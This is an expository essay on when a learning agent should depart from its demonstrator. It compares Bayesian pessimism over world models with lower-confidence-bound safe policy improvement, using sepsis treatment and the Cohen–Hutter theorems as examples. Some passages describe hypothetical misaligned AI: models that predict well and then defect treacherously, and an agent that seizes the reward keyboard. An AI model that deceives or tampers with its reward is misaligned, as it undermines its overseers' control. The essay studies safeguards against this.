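# When should a learner depart from its demonstrator? Bayesian pessimism over world models and lower confidence bounds compared

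## The problem of deciding when to depart from a demonstrated action

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, an expert demonstrates a task and the system fits a rule that maps each recorded situation to the expert's action. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts ALVINN and AlphaGo among the field's successes. ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon project of the 1980s, trained a small neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a human master, used a network initialised from human games. To do better than its teacher, a learner must at some point take an action that the teacher would not have taken, so it needs a test for when to do so.

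The test for when to depart from a demonstrated action can determine how patients are treated, as in septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure brought on by infection. Doctors give norepinephrine first, but it is unsettled when they should add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) derived a rule from hourly records of 3,608 patients in California. They used reinforcement learning, which searches for the sequence of actions that earns the most reward. Among 10,217 patients elsewhere, clinicians had started vasopressin in 31%, while the rule would have started it in 87%.

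Across all the validation data, the rule's estimated reward exceeded the clinicians' by 31 points (95% confidence interval 15 to 52), but among the 628 patients held back from the original hospitals the difference was 15 points and much less certain (−48 to 129). Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying (odds ratio 0.81). However, the matching was not assigned at random, and an unrecorded factor that shifted both the chance of matching and the chance of death by a little over 45% could explain the whole association. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, does not think the study shows that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

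If the rule is right, a system that always copies clinicians will keep withholding a useful drug. More demonstrations do not help, because they only make the copy more accurate. In *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) built a grid world with a simulated "careless" expert that acts optimally except in a few squares, where it picks the worst action nine times in ten. A perfect copy repeats these mistakes, even though the log also includes times when the expert chose another action in those squares and did better.

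### States, policies and values

At each step the learner is in a state s, which records what matters about the situation (vital signs, laboratory results, current doses), and takes an action. It receives a reward, which is a number, and the state changes. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow from s,

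V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Kalimouttou and colleagues set γ to 0.99 with steps of one hour, so a reward a day away counts for about 79% of an immediate one. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum for a learner that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Where no compact state will do, the whole history of observations and actions takes the place of s.

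The learner cannot observe Q and has to estimate it. One way is to use a world model ν, a hypothesis that gives the probabilities of observations and rewards given the history and the next action. The learner can use ν to compute Q_ν(s, a), the value action a would have in state s if ν were true. The other way is to fit a critic, a function that directly predicts the long-run reward of an action in a state. A hat, as in Q̂, marks an estimate.

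### Overestimation through selection

If the learner takes the action with the highest Q̂, its estimate for that action will be too high on average, even if the estimate for each action is unbiased. An action can rank first because it is good or because its value is overestimated, and taking the maximum favours both. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces a calculation by James Smith and Robert Winkler, whose 2006 paper seems to have introduced the name. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates are independent and unbiased with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options, it averages 1.54.

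The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, which is correct on average. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's, so on average its estimate cannot fall below its true value.

Andrew Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the forecast can be wrong while the choice is still the best one available. That is fair when all the options are about equally uncertain. A learner with a demonstrator usually faces unequal uncertainty, because the log contains many examples of the demonstrated action and few of the alternatives, whose estimates are therefore noisy. Suppose the learner knows that the demonstrated action is worth 0, and ten alternatives are each worth −0.5 but are estimated with independent normal errors of standard deviation one. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.04 and exceeds zero about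 97.5% of the time. A learner that follows the highest estimate will depart that often and lose 0.5 each time, so the curse here produces bad decisions as well as bad forecasts.

In reinforcement learning, the error can also compound. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed Q-learning, which sets the estimate for an action to the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. If n actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, each update is too high by γε(n−1)/(n+1) on average, and later updates use the inflated estimates. In one simulated robot experiment, the learned values often exceeded the correct targets by 10 or more, although the largest reward was 1.

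Checking the chosen policy on fresh data does not always expose the problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no policy could beat random assignment. A standard evaluation, which fills in unobserved outcomes from a fitted model, still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Those gains may well exist, as one of the research teams produced new estimates without such a model after seeing the critique. Splitting the data removes the error that comes from noise, but a systematic bias in the model can distort both the choice of policy and its evaluation in the same direction.

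According to Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026), Shengpu Tang and colleagues found that 80% of the sepsis papers they examined paired each treatment with a summary of the patient's condition that was complete only at the end of the time window, and so partly reflected the period after the treatment. Testing on data with the same misalignment hides the mistake. In simulation, the resulting systems would overtreat or undertreat in nearly half of patient states. Being cautious about noise doesn't fix this, because a low estimate computed from misaligned records still estimates the wrong quantity.

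### The deviation rule

What caution can do is raise the bar for the alternative. Let a be the demonstrated action, b a candidate to replace it, L(s, b) a cautious estimate of the value of b, and m a margin of zero or more. The learner takes b only if

L(s, b) > Q̂(s, a) + m,

and otherwise takes a. This is the general deviation rule, and the methods differ mainly in how they compute L.

The rule deliberately lowers the estimate for b but not for a, because it assumes the log contains plenty of evidence about a. If that assumption is false, Q̂(s, a) may be too low and the rule may accept a bad b, so m has to be large enough to cover the error.

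In the example with ten inferior alternatives, suppose *L* is the estimate minus 2.5 standard deviations and *m* is zero. The chance of a harmful departure drops from 97.5% to about 1.3%, but a single alternative that was better than *a* by one standard deviation would pass only about 7% of the time. Every choice of *L* involves this tradeoff, though more data eases it by shrinking the standard deviation.

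Sharma and colleagues use a count instead of a subtraction. Their algorithm considers b only if the log contains it at least N times in that state and its estimated value is no lower than the state's average under the demonstrator. Where no action qualifies, the output is "DEFER". On records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, with N at 50 and similar states pooled, the algorithm deferred more than 95% of the time, and it was the only method in their comparison whose estimated value exceeded the clinicians'. They also prove, for finitely many states, that with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy loses no more than

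V_max/(1 − γ) × √(log(C/δ)/N)

against the old one, where V_max is the largest possible value and C the number of state-action pairs with N or more observations. The guarantee is weak at realistic counts. Put in N = 50, C = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, and the permitted loss comes to more than 44 times V_max, when no policy can lose more than V_max in the first place. Bringing it down to a tenth of V_max would take roughly ten million observations of each pair.

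### Ignorance and chance

A cautious estimate should be low because the learner is ignorant, but outcomes also vary by chance. A patient who receives the right drug at the right hour may still die. Statisticians call the randomness that remains however much one knows aleatoric uncertainty, and they call ignorance about the true probabilities epistemic uncertainty. Smith and Winkler make the same distinction when they separate an option's true value, which an unlimited analysis would reveal, from the outcome the decision maker eventually gets.

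Since Q is already an average over outcomes, the deviation rule need not penalise chance itself. Someone who dislikes gambles may want it to, but that is a separate preference. Chance matters indirectly because it slows learning. If single outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, the mean of 100 outcomes has a standard error of 1, and reducing that error to 0.1 takes 10,000 outcomes.

Which data the learner gets also matters. A longer log reduces uncertainty about actions the demonstrator takes, but it gives no direct evidence about actions the demonstrator never takes. A learner confined to the log may therefore never resolve uncertainty that an experiment would remove. Coverage usually refers to how well the data include the states and actions that the new policy would reach.

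### One coin, two kinds of bound

A coin can illustrate the two standard ways of quantifying uncertainty. Let heads represent the success of an alternative action b, and let p be the unknown probability of heads. Suppose the demonstrated action succeeds 75% of the time, and ten tosses of the coin all come up heads.

A Bayesian starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and multiplies it by the probability of the data under each value to get the posterior. If the prior is uniform, the posterior probability that p lies below x is x¹¹, which equals 5% at x = 0.762. The interval from 0.762 to 1 is then a 95% credible set, a set of hypotheses that holds 95% of the posterior. This probability refers to p, with the ten heads held fixed, and it depends on the prior. Someone who began 99% sure that the coin was fair, with the remaining 1% spread uniformly,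 would still give a fair coin a probability of about 52% after ten heads, and their lower bound would be 0.5.

A frequentist uses no prior and finds the value of p at which ten heads in ten tosses has probability 5%. Solving p¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.741, which is a 95% lower confidence bound. The 95% refers to the procedure. Whatever p is, at least 95% of repetitions of the ten-toss experiment give a bound that does not exceed p. If p is 0.70, for instance, only a run of ten heads gives a bound that is too high, and that happens in 2.8% of repetitions. This guarantee does not imply that, given ten heads, p exceeds 0.741 with probability 95%.

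When m = 0, the Bayesian with the uniform prior departs from the demonstrator, since its lower bound of 0.762 exceeds 0.75, while the frequentist does not. The gap is small and the threshold is contrived, but the two bounds mean different things. For a coin whose p is exactly 0.75, the Bayesian bound exceeds p in 5.6% of repetitions, more than the nominal 5%. The Bayesian's 95% guarantee holds on average over coins drawn from the prior, but not necessarily for each coin.

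Selection also affects the two methods differently. With ten coins and a separate 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is too high can reach 40%, and the highest bound is a likely candidate. The frequentist can correct for this by requiring 99.5% confidence for each bound, which lowers the bound for ten heads to 0.589. The Bayesian needs no such correction, because Smith and Winkler show that choosing by posterior means removes the expected disappointment, though Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities.

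### Two independent choices

People who argue about cautious learners often treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether the caution applies to world models or to values, and the second is whether the uncertainty is Bayesian or frequentist. All four combinations of answers are sensible ways to compute L(s, b).

| | Bayesian | Frequentist |
|---|---|---|
| Caution about world models | the lowest value of b under any model in a credible set | the lowest value of b under any model in a confidence set |
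| Caution about values | a low quantile of the posterior for the value of b | an estimate of the value of b minus a bound on its error |

Judging b by the worst plausible model and judging it by the 5% quantile can give different answers from the same posterior. The plausible models form a credible set that holds 95% of the posterior. Each of them puts the value of b at or above the set's minimum, so that minimum cannot be above the 5% quantile. Using the minimum is therefore at least as cautious as using the quantile, and sometimes far more cautious.

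Methods can apply caution about values at different points. Sharma and colleagues describe a task in which a good action appears often in the log but leads to one of many states that each appear rarely. A method that penalizes each rarely visited state rejects the action, while one that averages the returns observed after the action accepts it, because that average is based on many observations.

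The pessimistic agent judges actions by the worst world models in its posterior, while the usual lower-confidence-bound (LCB) critic lowers its estimate by a multiple of its estimated uncertainty. They are in opposite corners of the table because they differ both in being Bayesian or frequentist and in using world models or a critic. A difference in their behaviour is therefore not enough on its own to favour Bayesian methods over frequentist ones, or models over critics.

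### A mentor or a log

The deviation rule ends with "otherwise take a", so the learner needs a source for a. The source may be a mentor, which is a person or trusted policy that the learner can ask to choose the action while it is acting, or only a baseline policy, which is the fixed policy that produced the logged data.

A mentor can respond to a situation that no record contains, which takes the mentor's time but gives the learner a new observation where it was unsure. A learner with only a log has to estimate what the baseline policy would have done, and in an unfamiliar state that estimate is as unreliable as any other. SPIBB, an established method that falls back on the baseline policy for rarely observed actions, needs that policy as an input, and Sharma and colleagues found that its worst-case results deteriorated when they had to estimate the policy from data.

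Their own algorithm falls between the two cases. It learns from a log without access to the baseline policy, but "DEFER" is useful only if a clinician is present to take over. Because the algorithm trains once on a fixed batch, it doesn't learn from the clinician's decisions and will keep deferring in the same states. A learner that updates on its mentor's choices may eventually stop needing to ask.

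## The case for judging actions by the worst plausible world model

Some of the worst harms have never been recorded, and nobody can list them all in advance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a reinforcement learner that should still avoid them. It can ask a mentor for help, and does so less and less often as it learns. The design is idealised, since no computer could run it with a rich set of world models, but it comes with proofs.

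Judging actions by the worst plausible world model assumes little about the environment. What happens next may depend on the entire history, the learner may never meet the same situation twice, and some mistakes may be permanent. The proofs require one strong assumption, realizability, which means that the true environment, μ, is among the countably many world models to which the learner gives non-zero prior weight.

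### How the agent acts and when it asks

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and Hutter multiply the discounted sum by 1 − γ so that values do too. At each step the agent updates the weight of every world model by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the models by posterior weight and collects them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a chosen share β. This top set is a credible set, and a higher β makes the agent more pessimistic. For each policy, the agent finds the lowest value under any model in the top set, and it selects the policy whose lowest value is highest:

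π^β = argmax_π min_ν V_ν^π(h),

where h is the history so far and ν ranges over the top set. The value that this policy attains in its worst model is the pessimistic value, Y.

Suppose four world models have posterior probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and β is 0.95. The first two total only 90%, so the agent must also consider the third. A familiar routine is worth 0.5 in every model, while a new plan is worth 0.9 in the first two models and 0.1 in the third. The new plan is worth more than 0.8 on average, but its worst case is 0.1, so the agent keeps to the routine. If β were 0.85, the agent would consider only the first two models and switch to the new plan.

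The cut-off is necessary because, for every action, a rich class contains some model in which that action ends badly. A minimum over the whole class would therefore rule out every action. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments in which Chris Gaskett found that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

A separate rule determines when the agent asks. It keeps a second posterior, over policies that the mentor might be following, and updates it only on the steps where the mentor acts. At every step it draws one of these mentor models and one world model at random, in proportion to their posterior weights, and computes X, the value of following that mentor model in that world. It also draws a positive random number Z, for instance uniformly between 0 and 2. The agent hands the choice to the mentor if

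X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

The agent takes the option with the highest worst-case value, even if that value is only 0.01, so it can act when some plausible model rates the option poorly. Disagreement among the models does not by itself make the agent ask the mentor. If the draw puts the mentor's value at 0.9 and Y is 0.5, the agent asks only when Z is below 0.4, which happens one time in five.

This comparison is more lenient than the deviation rule of the previous section. The agent acts for itself whenever Y ≥ X − Z and Y is not zero, which amounts to using a random, negative margin m. The protection comes from taking the minimum over models and from always asking when Y = 0. The designers must never give a reward of zero, so that this case arises only finitely often.

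Because the noise Z can be arbitrarily small, an agent whose mentor stays better by any fixed amount will keep asking the mentor. Z can also exceed 1, so unless Y is zero, the agent sometimes acts for itself regardless of the comparison and learns what its own policy leads to.

Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that plans far enough ahead to get within a chosen error of the best pessimistic value. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, it plans 459 steps ahead. Even with two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are more than 10⁴¹⁴ possible continuations to evaluate. The algorithm takes a fresh minimum at each planned step, so the worst case can switch between models along the way. This makes the algorithm at least as cautious as the definition.

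### Matching the mentor in the limit

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually comes up to the mentor's or exceeds it:

lim inf [V_μ^{π^β}(h) − V_μ^{π^m}(h)] ≥ 0,

where π^m is the mentor's policy and the limit is over time. They also prove that the probability of asking goes to zero.

The argument relies on a property of Bayesian prediction: if a model keeps a positive share of the posterior, its predictions of what the agent will observe must converge to the truth. Eventually this holds for every model in the top set. Suppose the mentor's policy stayed better than the agent's by some fixed amount. The agent would then keep asking the mentor with a probability that does not fade, so it would see where the mentor's actions lead. Its top models would come to predict those consequences correctly over any fixed number of steps. If the advantage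 showed up within those steps, the agent would take the same actions itself. The advantage would therefore have to lie ever further in the future, where discounting would shrink it below any fixed amount.

Neither result gives a finite time bound. For example, if the learner asked for help at step t with probability 1/t, that probability would tend to zero as the theorem requires. The learner would be expected to ask about 14 questions in the first million steps, but it would never stop asking. Cohen and Hutter would have liked finite bounds, but they explain that bounds on regret, the reward lost relative to a better policy, are impossible in fully general environments because of traps. An untried action may be the best one or may ruin everything, and a learner without help can find out which only by trying it.

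The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that this allows for catastrophe. An agent that has already ruined its prospects matches the mentor, since the mentor could do no better from the same position. They instead compare their algorithm with a mentor who started from the same initial state and acted independently from then on. They prove that the algorithm's regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T, if knowledge about one state carries over to similar states. The regret bound grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. With ten dimensions, the bound on average regret per step falls by less than half over the first million steps.

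Rates now also exist for an agent closely related to the 2020 one. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) replace the minimum over models with ordinary expected value, but give the agent a prior that allows for rewards as low as a large negative number −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, a novel plan offers little gain and risks a large loss. The agent hands over to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times, with probability t^(−1/3), for stretches that grow with the logarithm of t.

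Ebtekar and Cohen bound this agent's regret against the best of several mentors at order T^(2/3+ε) for any small ε. However, the schedule in their theorem requires a lot of mentor time. With γ = 0.99, the random stretches alone would leave a mentor in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

### The precedent theorem and its proof

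The safety result concerns unprecedented events. An event E is a set of histories that each end in an action, so the history up to and including the latest action determines whether E has just happened. A concrete example is opening a particular valve. In a post that shares the paper's title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen gives the less concrete example that everyone is probably about to be dead.

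The designers need not be able to define E. They choose a class containing every world model that a computer can run within certain time and memory limits, and a check for E must fit within slightly tighter limits. Delayed harm can also count, since "taking an action that will probably lead to E later" is an event too, but it may be much harder to compute.

The theorem is that, if β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent never causes E unless an action chosen by the mentor has already caused it.

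The proof uses a world model, μ_E, that matches the true environment μ until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. A program for μ_E need only run μ and check for E at each step, so μ_E belongs to the class and has some prior weight. Let c_E be the ratio of its prior weight to that of μ, w(μ_E)/w(μ).

Until E happens, μ and μ_E give every observation and reward the same probability, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor at each step. Their ratio therefore stays at c_E, and no evidence from before E can favor μ over μ_E.

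Suppose the posterior weight of μ_E is above 1 − β. The models outside the top set have a combined weight below 1 − β, so μ_E must be in the set. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a worst-case value of zero. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. Otherwise, Y is zero and the agent asks the mentor. In either case, the agent does not cause E on its own.

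The agent can therefore fail only if the weight of μ_E has dropped to 1 − β or lower, which means the true model's weight has dropped to (1 − β)/c_E or lower. This weight tends to rise because the data come from the true model, but an unlucky sequence of observations can lower it. The last step is to bound the probability of such a drop.

Take the inverse of the truth's posterior weight, 1/w. Let p(x) be the true probability of the next observation and reward x, and let q(x) be the average probability of x over all the models, weighted by the posterior. After x arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies w by p(x)/q(x), and so multiplies 1/w by q(x)/p(x). Since x arrives with probability p(x), the expected multiplier is

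Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) ≤ 1.

On average, then, 1/w never grows. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler in a fair game. If such wealth had a better than 1 in c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value, a gambler could play until it did, stop there, and come out ahead on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance that the truth's weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. This is Doob's maximal inequality. With c set to c_E·w(μ)/(1 − β), it gives

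P(the agent causes E first) ≤ (1 − β)/(c_E·w(μ)).

This bound depends on the event only through c_E. For any event whose ratio is at least as large, the bound can fail only if the true model's weight takes the same unlucky fall, so a single bound covers all such events at once, however many there are. This is useful to someone worried about harms that nobody has thought of.

In one corollary, E is any action that the mentor would never choose. The agent probably does not take this action before the mentor does, and the mentor never takes it, so it probably never happens.

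### The failure bound in numbers

Suppose the true environment has prior weight w(μ) = 0.01 and c_E is 0.001. An agent with β = 0.95 then has a failure bound of 0.05/0.00001 = 5,000, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 5% requires 1 − β = 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the top set must hold more than 99.99995% of the posterior.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the factor w(μ) is less of a problem than it appears. The mentor could choose the first N actions, and the learner could then use the resulting posterior as its prior. The observations would already have discredited many wrong models, and the true model could hold a large share of the posterior weight.

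The reply partly works. If the true environment ended up with nearly all the weight, the bound would shrink a hundredfold and 1 − β could be about 5 × 10⁻⁵. But no amount of mentor-led data changes c_E, because μ and μ_E predict the same data until E happens. An agent that has almost identified the true environment still gives μ_E only a thousandth of its posterior. With β = 0.95, the top set would then contain only the true environment and exclude μ_E.

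The size of c_E depends on how hard the event is to describe. If the prior halves a model's weight for each additional bit in its program, a ratio of 0.001 corresponds to about ten additional bits. For an event that takes 100 bits to specify, c_E is about 10⁻³⁰, and 1 − β must be even smaller. The golden-handcuffs agent has a tighter safety bound, which Ebtekar and Cohen say does not depend on the environment's complexity. But it also protects only against events with short descriptions.

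An agent may avoid E at a much lower β than the theorem's guarantee requires, because μ_E is probably not the only plausible model in which E ends badly.

### What the theorem leaves open

The protection ends once the mentor has caused E. The next reward is above zero, which has probability zero under μ_E, so μ_E's weight drops to zero. The agent may then cause E whenever that looks worthwhile. "E for the second time" is technically a new event, and the theorem applies to it if the class can check for it, but it takes longer to describe and so has a lower ratio.

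Cohen and Hutter also asked whether a sufficiently pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor, and they found a counterexample. In it, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. For every value of β, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half with probability 1. An observer who compares "fair coin" with "coin slightly biased towards heads" will eventually be 99% sure that the coin is not fair.

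Cohen and Hutter are not troubled by this, since the agent has only noticed that heads gives more reward. But the precedent theorem can also apply to the event "the observer becomes 99% sure". If β is high enough for the theorem to cover this event, the agent will probably not cause it. The event is still certain to happen, so the mentor must make the toss that takes the observer to 99%, after the agent's own choices have brought the observer much of the way there. This keeps the agent within the theorem, but a mentor who looks only at the present choice may not see that the observer is close to 99%.

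### Imitation without rewards

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) applies the same kind of pessimism to a learner that has no rewards and tries only to act as its demonstrator would. The demonstrator stays available and so serves as the mentor. The learner's hypotheses are now policies the demonstrator might be following.

The learner ranks these demonstrator models by posterior weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If four models have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and α is 0.1, the learner drops the last one, because 0.05 is less than a tenth of the total. At α = 0.01 it keeps all four. A smaller α makes the learner more cautious because it keeps more models.

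For each action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any model in this set assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose three models put the probability of "continue" at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, and the only alternative is "stop". The minima are 0.6 for continuing and 0.1 for stopping, so the learner asks with probability 0.3.

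The phrase about every plausible model approving is much more accurate here, because the learner won't take an action unaided if any model in the set gives it zero probability. Randomness in the demonstrator's behavior doesn't by itself make the learner ask questions. If every model predicts that the demonstrator tosses a fair coin, the minimum probabilities add up to 1 and the learner tosses a fair coin too.

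Unlike the 2020 results, the bounds are finite. Let θ_t be the probability of asking at step t, |A| the number of actions, and w the prior weight of the true demonstrator model. Then

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A|·α⁻³·(24/w + 12).

The cube arises because a bound on squared prediction errors covers only the data the learner sees, and the learner sees the demonstrator's choice only when it asks. This adds another factor of θ_t. The expected number of questions in the first t steps therefore grows no faster than t^(2/3).

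The true model stays in the set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w. This follows from the maximal inequality, since the true model can drop out only if its posterior weight falls below α. While it remains, the learner is never more likely to take an action unaided than the demonstrator is to take that action. Including the steps on which the learner asks, each action is at most 1 + θ_t times as likely as under the demonstrator.

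From this, Cohen and colleagues derive a bound on bad events, assuming that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose the earlier actions. Let d be the probability of the event within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout, let p be its probability under the learner while the true model stays in the set, and let s be the right-hand side of the bound on questions. Their proof gives

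d ≥ p·exp(−(t²s/p)^(1/3)).

The inequality gives a strong result when d is zero, because p must then be zero as well, but it is very weak for events that are merely improbable. With 1,000 steps, two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, it rules out p = 1 only if d is below about 10^(−734,000).

The learner did far better in a simulation, where Cohen and colleagues had it imitate a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The agent chooses four features of each restaurant at random, with probabilities suited to the client. The learner considered about half a million possible models of the agent. A client would leave after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations no longer followed the right probabilities. Over 32,768 steps, including roughly 12,000 recommendations, the learner asked the agent for help an average of about 487 times across 20 runs, and no client left.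 If the half-million models had equal prior weight, the theoretical bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking would be about 10⁵⁰, so the theorem does not explain why the learner asked so rarely.

Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether anyone can improve it. They say the main weaknesses are needing a true demonstrator model in the class and having to choose α without knowing w.

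The comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's 2021 AI Alignment Forum post about the work, include a long exchange about how much a small w matters. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a scenario with N hypotheses about a demonstrator, one of them correct, and N dangerous decisions. At one decision, unknown to the learner, all the wrong hypotheses agree on a catastrophic action. At each of the others, only one wrong hypothesis disagrees with the correct hypothesis. The learner cannot tell these cases apart, so it has to ask every time, and the number of questions grows as 1/w. Christiano thought that w could be small enough to make that number unacceptable.

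Cohen accepted the example but thought it unrealistic. He argued that early observations would each eliminate a large fraction of the wrong models, so at first the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Christiano answered that the safety argument would then depend on this informal claim rather than on the theorem, and that the claim needed a proof.

Vanessa Kosoy, who had earlier studied learners that delegate to a mentor, sketched part of such a learner for deterministic demonstrators with two actions. She assumed that the true hypothesis has a prior probability of at least δ, and that malign hypotheses, which predict well until a wrong prediction would serve some other end, have a total prior probability of at most ε. Her learner asks the demonstrator what to do unless one action leads by more than ε or no surviving hypothesis predicts the other action. Under these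 assumptions, it asks about log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions.

That moved the disagreement to the ratio ε/δ. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that it was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen expected honest models to be simpler, because a treacherous model has to compute the right answer and also determine when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, because the shortest way to get the right answer may involve a program that searches for other programs. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure the ratio.

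### Why its proponents prefer it

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that even if an imitator can be this cautious, a pessimistic reward maximiser is worth having because it may do much better than its mentor. People often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and an agent with β = 0.99 should be able to exploit them. The only stronger performance guarantee known for general environments is that the agent eventually does as well as the best possible policy, and this requires unsafe exploration.

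Cohen and Hutter are comfortable with imitation where matching human performance is enough. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they examine six arguments that an advanced learner trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction, and explain why they think each is wrong.

The method also requires little of the mentor. In some other schemes, a supervisor watches the learner and blocks dangerous actions, which means recognising dangers the supervisor may never have seen. The pessimistic agent needs a mentor who reliably avoids causing the catastrophe. People may well manage that without understanding every way a more capable system could go wrong.

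Cohen finds another argument more intuitive than the theorem. Suppose operators reward an agent by typing a number on a keyboard. The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well: that reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and that it depends on which keys someone presses. An ordinary reward maximiser that gave the keyboard hypothesis enough weight would have a reason to seize the keyboard. If both hypotheses are in the top set, a pessimistic agent values seizing it no more than the satisfaction hypothesis does, which is presumably very little. Both hypotheses are fairly simple, so Cohen expects this to work at a much lower β than the theorem would require for a catastrophe. The paper presents the argument as motivation, not as a settled result.

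Cohen's *Safety cases for Pessimism*, which also proposes training an adversary to supply the bad world models, addresses the worry that a pessimistic agent will be too timid to be useful. Mentor data can force the plausible models to rate certain courses of action as fine, and designers could restrict the pessimism to chosen questions, such as whether the agent is lying. If the agent is still too cautious, Cohen writes, that "would be a graceful failure, rather than a catastrophic one". According to the earlier post, an agent with β high enough to be safe might never become much better than a human.

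If the agent defers indefinitely, the outcome depends on the mentor. In the septic shock case, patients get the care they would have received anyway. A commenter on Cohen's post called such an agent a strange sort of conservative, because even extreme circumstances don't lead it to take extreme action. If an emergency calls for something that has never been done, the agent will leave it to the mentor, who has to be there in time.

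## The case for lower confidence bounds on value

To be useful in a hospital or a factory, a learner must work from existing records and run on an ordinary computer. Methods based on lower confidence bounds can do this, and they don't need a prior over world models. In tabular problems, where the learner can keep a separate count for every action in every state, they also have guarantees that hold for a finite amount of data. Cohen and Hutter's agent lacks such guarantees.

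The goal of safe policy improvement is to learn a policy from a fixed log that, with high probability, is at least as good as the baseline or worse by no more than a stated amount. "Safe" refers only to expected reward.

High-confidence policy improvement, an early approach, applies the deviation rule to whole policies. It weights each logged trajectory by how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce it than the demonstrator was, then computes a lower confidence bound on the new policy's value from the weighted returns. Each weight is a product of ratios, one per step, so a few trajectories soon dominate the estimate. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) cites a proof that the data this approach needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and proposes a rule that works one action at a time.

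### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

The SPIBB algorithm counts how often the log contains each action in each state. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy takes the action exactly as often as the baseline does. The rest of the probability in that state goes to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. The algorithm then re-estimates the values under the new policy and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

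Laroche and colleagues illustrate one step with four actions, two of which have too little data. The last column shows a relaxed variant in which a rare action can lose probability but not gain any.

| Action | Estimated value | Enough data? | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
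| 4 | 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimated value, but that estimate is based on little data, so the action's probability stays at 0.2. The average estimated value still rises from 2.6 to 3.0, or to 3.2 in the relaxed variant.

Let M̂ be the world model whose probabilities are the frequencies in the log, and let ρ(π, M) be the value of policy π from the starting state if M were true. The theorem for the unrelaxed algorithm is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its policy is worth at least the baseline's value minus ζ in the true environment, where

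ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) × √((2/N) log(2|X||A|2^|X|/δ)) − ρ(π_new, M̂) + ρ(π_b, M̂).

Here |X| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, V_max a bound on the size of the return, and π_b the baseline policy. The last two terms subtract the improvement that M̂ predicts. If that improvement is large enough, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a gain. The formula contains no prior, although Laroche and colleagues call their bounds Bayesian.

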